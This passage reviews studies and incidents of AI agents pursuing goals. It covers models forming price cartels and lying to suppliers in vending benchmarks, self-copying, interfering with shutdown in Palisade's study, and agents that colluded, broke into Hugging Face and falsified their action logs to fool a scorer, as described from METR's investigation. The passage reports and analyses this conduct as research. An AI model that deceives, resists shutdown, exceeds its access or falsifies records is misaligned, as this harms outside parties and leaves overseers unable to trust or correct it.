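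Conduct has also varied between models in the same family. In February 2026, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had organised a price cartel, sent rivals to expensive suppliers and later denied doing so. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reported that two later models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, had also formed cartels and deceived others. Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often and no longer showed the other kinds of misconduct. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that deception had returned with Claude Fable 5, which falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. Fable 5 also planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate the rival's prices. In other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

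The models behaved differently when told to make money, which suggests that the instruction alone does not produce this behaviour. Their training probably matters a good deal, and developers can presumably change it. Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and earned less, so honesty may reduce profit. But Andon Labs also found that Opus 4.8 did poorly on an unrelated test, so its lower earnings may have had another cause.

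Models have also not become reliably good at business. In *AutoVend* (2026), a test released in October, agents run a network of vending machines, and every restocking visit costs money. Four of the five language-model agents did worse than a fixed set of rules for managing stock.

A model that treats the vending test as a game might behave differently in a real shop, since many games allow bluffing and a simulated supplier loses nothing when a model lies to it. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models invent their own businesses and try to make a profit from real customers. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the first results, from December. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each ran five businesses, with $1,000 per business and no human help.

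All 15 lost money, so every model would have done better to leave the $1,000 in the bank. A service called Santa Picked Up made four sales and lost $177, while Same Day Funeral Programs made two and lost $503. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 per business and no sales. It spent little on advertising and would not accept websites' terms of service.

Seventy-seven hours is a short time to recover the cost of starting a business, so the losses do not show that these models could never make a profit. The rules also banned unsolicited messages and required easy refunds, which removed some opportunities to mistreat customers.

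Losing money may itself change how an agent behaves. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026) simulated an economy of small businesses run by AI agents, many of which went bankrupt. Financial pressure changed which tools the agents used and how often, and they often tried to escape it in harmful ways. The researchers had told the agents to make money but had not told them to break the law.

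However, the experiment put the harmful options within reach, so it is better evidence of what agents do when given such options than of whether they would look for them. A profit maximiser has a reason to take greater risks as it approaches bankruptcy, because a bankrupt business can earn nothing more. But a language model could also behave this way by imitating the many stories about desperate business owners in its training data.

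### When two goals turn into one

The business tests give a model a single goal from the start. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) instead gave models goals to keep in balance, and found that the models sometimes ended up maximising one of them.

Researchers tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini on four simple tasks, with ten trials of 100 steps for each. In one task, the model had to keep two quantities, A and B, near their targets while both fluctuated at random. After every step, the model saw both quantities and its reward. The reward fell as either quantity moved away from its target, and too much was as bad as too little.

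Here is part of one trial with GPT-4o mini:

| Step | Amount added to A and B | A's distance from target | B's distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3, 0 | 4 | 301 |
| 31 | 0, 15 | 6 | 309 |
| 32 | 0, 20 | 10 | 327 |
| 33 | 0, 25 | 7 | 354 |
| 97 | 0, 315 | 6 | 10,342 |
| 99 | 0, 325 | −6 | 10,984 |

By step 30, B was far above its target and the best choice was to add nothing to it, but the model added more and more.

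In another task, more of either goal, A or B, was always better, but each extra unit added less value than the one before. Claude 3.5 Haiku began by dividing its effort fairly evenly between them. In one trial, it put everything into A from step 11 and was still doing so at step 100, when A had reached 1,076 and B was stuck at 154. If each total were worth its square root, the next unit of B would then have been worth about 2.6 times as much as the next unit of A.

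Both models usually kept a single quantity steady. With two, they often did well at first but failed long before their context windows were full. A hint in the prompt about the need for balance helped considerably in the second task but did not prevent every failure.

These models pursued a single quantity even though they were instructed to seek balance and the reward they were shown favoured it. They may not have been *maximising* anything, however. GPT-4o mini's choices in the table made its reward worse and rose by five at each step, as if it were predicting the next number in a sequence it had started. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest this explanation, which they call self-imitation. They also suggest that the models may fall back on unbounded maximisation when the task confuses them.

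These two explanations lead to different predictions. A maximiser that found a faster way to raise B would switch to it, while a model copying its own earlier behaviour would continue the pattern. The experiment did not test for this difference. It also used two small, outdated models, and Pihlakas and Kuriakose present selected failures instead of overall scores, so we cannot tell from the trials how common the problem is in current systems.

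*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*, a 2025 paper by Yufei He and colleagues, examines whether models trained directly by reinforcement learning are more likely than those trained on human feedback to pursue instrumental goals, which are intermediate steps towards a final goal. In some of the first experiments, a model told to make money tried to copy itself without being asked. Instrumental convergence predicts this behaviour, but the model could also have picked it up from the many written accounts of AI systems copying themselves.

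### Finishing the task despite a shutdown

According to the theory of shutdown incentives, a model whose goal is to complete a task has a reason to avoid being switched off first. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of simple problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Several models, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, sometimes interfered with the shutdown to continue working. In the most extreme condition, one model did so 97 per cent of the time.

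Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that the prompt had caused the result. They argued that the models had received conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, without being told which mattered more. When they changed the prompt to make clear that the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped resisting.

A paperclip maximiser would resist shutdown however people worded the request. If a clearer instruction stops a model from resisting, the model probably has no fixed goal of finishing its task or staying on. Schlatter and colleagues also found that wording had a large effect on resistance, though some models in their tests interfered with shutdown even after an explicit instruction not to. People often give unclear instructions outside the laboratory too, and a model that resolves the ambiguity by disabling a control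 can do harm even if it has no goal of staying on.

### Agents that wanted to know how they were scored

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing many AI agents on cybersecurity problems when some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation organisation METR sent researchers to OpenAI to find out why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test scored their work, and that stealing the answers was a less important motive.

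Each agent had to break into a piece of software using one particular flaw, and was told that any other method would count as a failure. By mistake, perhaps 30 to 40 per cent of the problems were impossible to solve this way. Agents given these problems began to look for ways to cheat.

OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. They soon worked out how to produce the answers but did not use them, because they believed the scorer would also read the record of their work and reject an answer obtained by the wrong method. Many then set out to deceive it, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, hoping to learn more about the scorer.

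The agents attacked an outside company to get around a check for the right method. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched that check on, so the agents could have passed with the answers they already had.

The agents also tried to tamper with the records of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the records METR examined contained falsified entries, all of them small tests. When the agents gave a reason for wanting to change the records, it was to fool the automatic scorer, not the people at OpenAI. Anyone using those records to supervise the agents would have seen the same false information.

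The prompt did not ask for any of this. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but they joined in because they thought the research would help other agents. It is unclear whether training had rewarded similar behaviour, because OpenAI and METR had agreed that the inquiry would not cover the behaviour's origins. One researcher said the agents had been trained to work with other agents, which might explain why they accepted one another's requests so readily.

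These agents pursued a proxy, like the factory agent that spins its counter. They pursued a passing score even when the task was impossible, whereas a paperclip maximiser's goal is actual paperclips. But their attack on Hugging Face resembles the thought experiment in how they treated people outside the test. They broke in because they had inferred that the company had information they could use, not out of hostility towards it.

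Self-preservation fits the evidence less well. Some agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing, and others pressed agents that were nearly finished to do the same for the benefit of the group. An agent pursuing only its own score would have refused. Agents that share a goal can still pursue it after losing some of the group, as Bostrom expected of software that can copy itself. However, a trained habit of helping other agents would produce much the same behaviour.

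METR's researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had more than a thousand very long records to examine, so they had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that had powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. They found that it made mistakes and often favoured the agents, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from the report, though METR says that nothing important to the conclusions was removed without disclosure. The other 95 per cent or so of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so the incident is weaker evidence about the systems the public uses.
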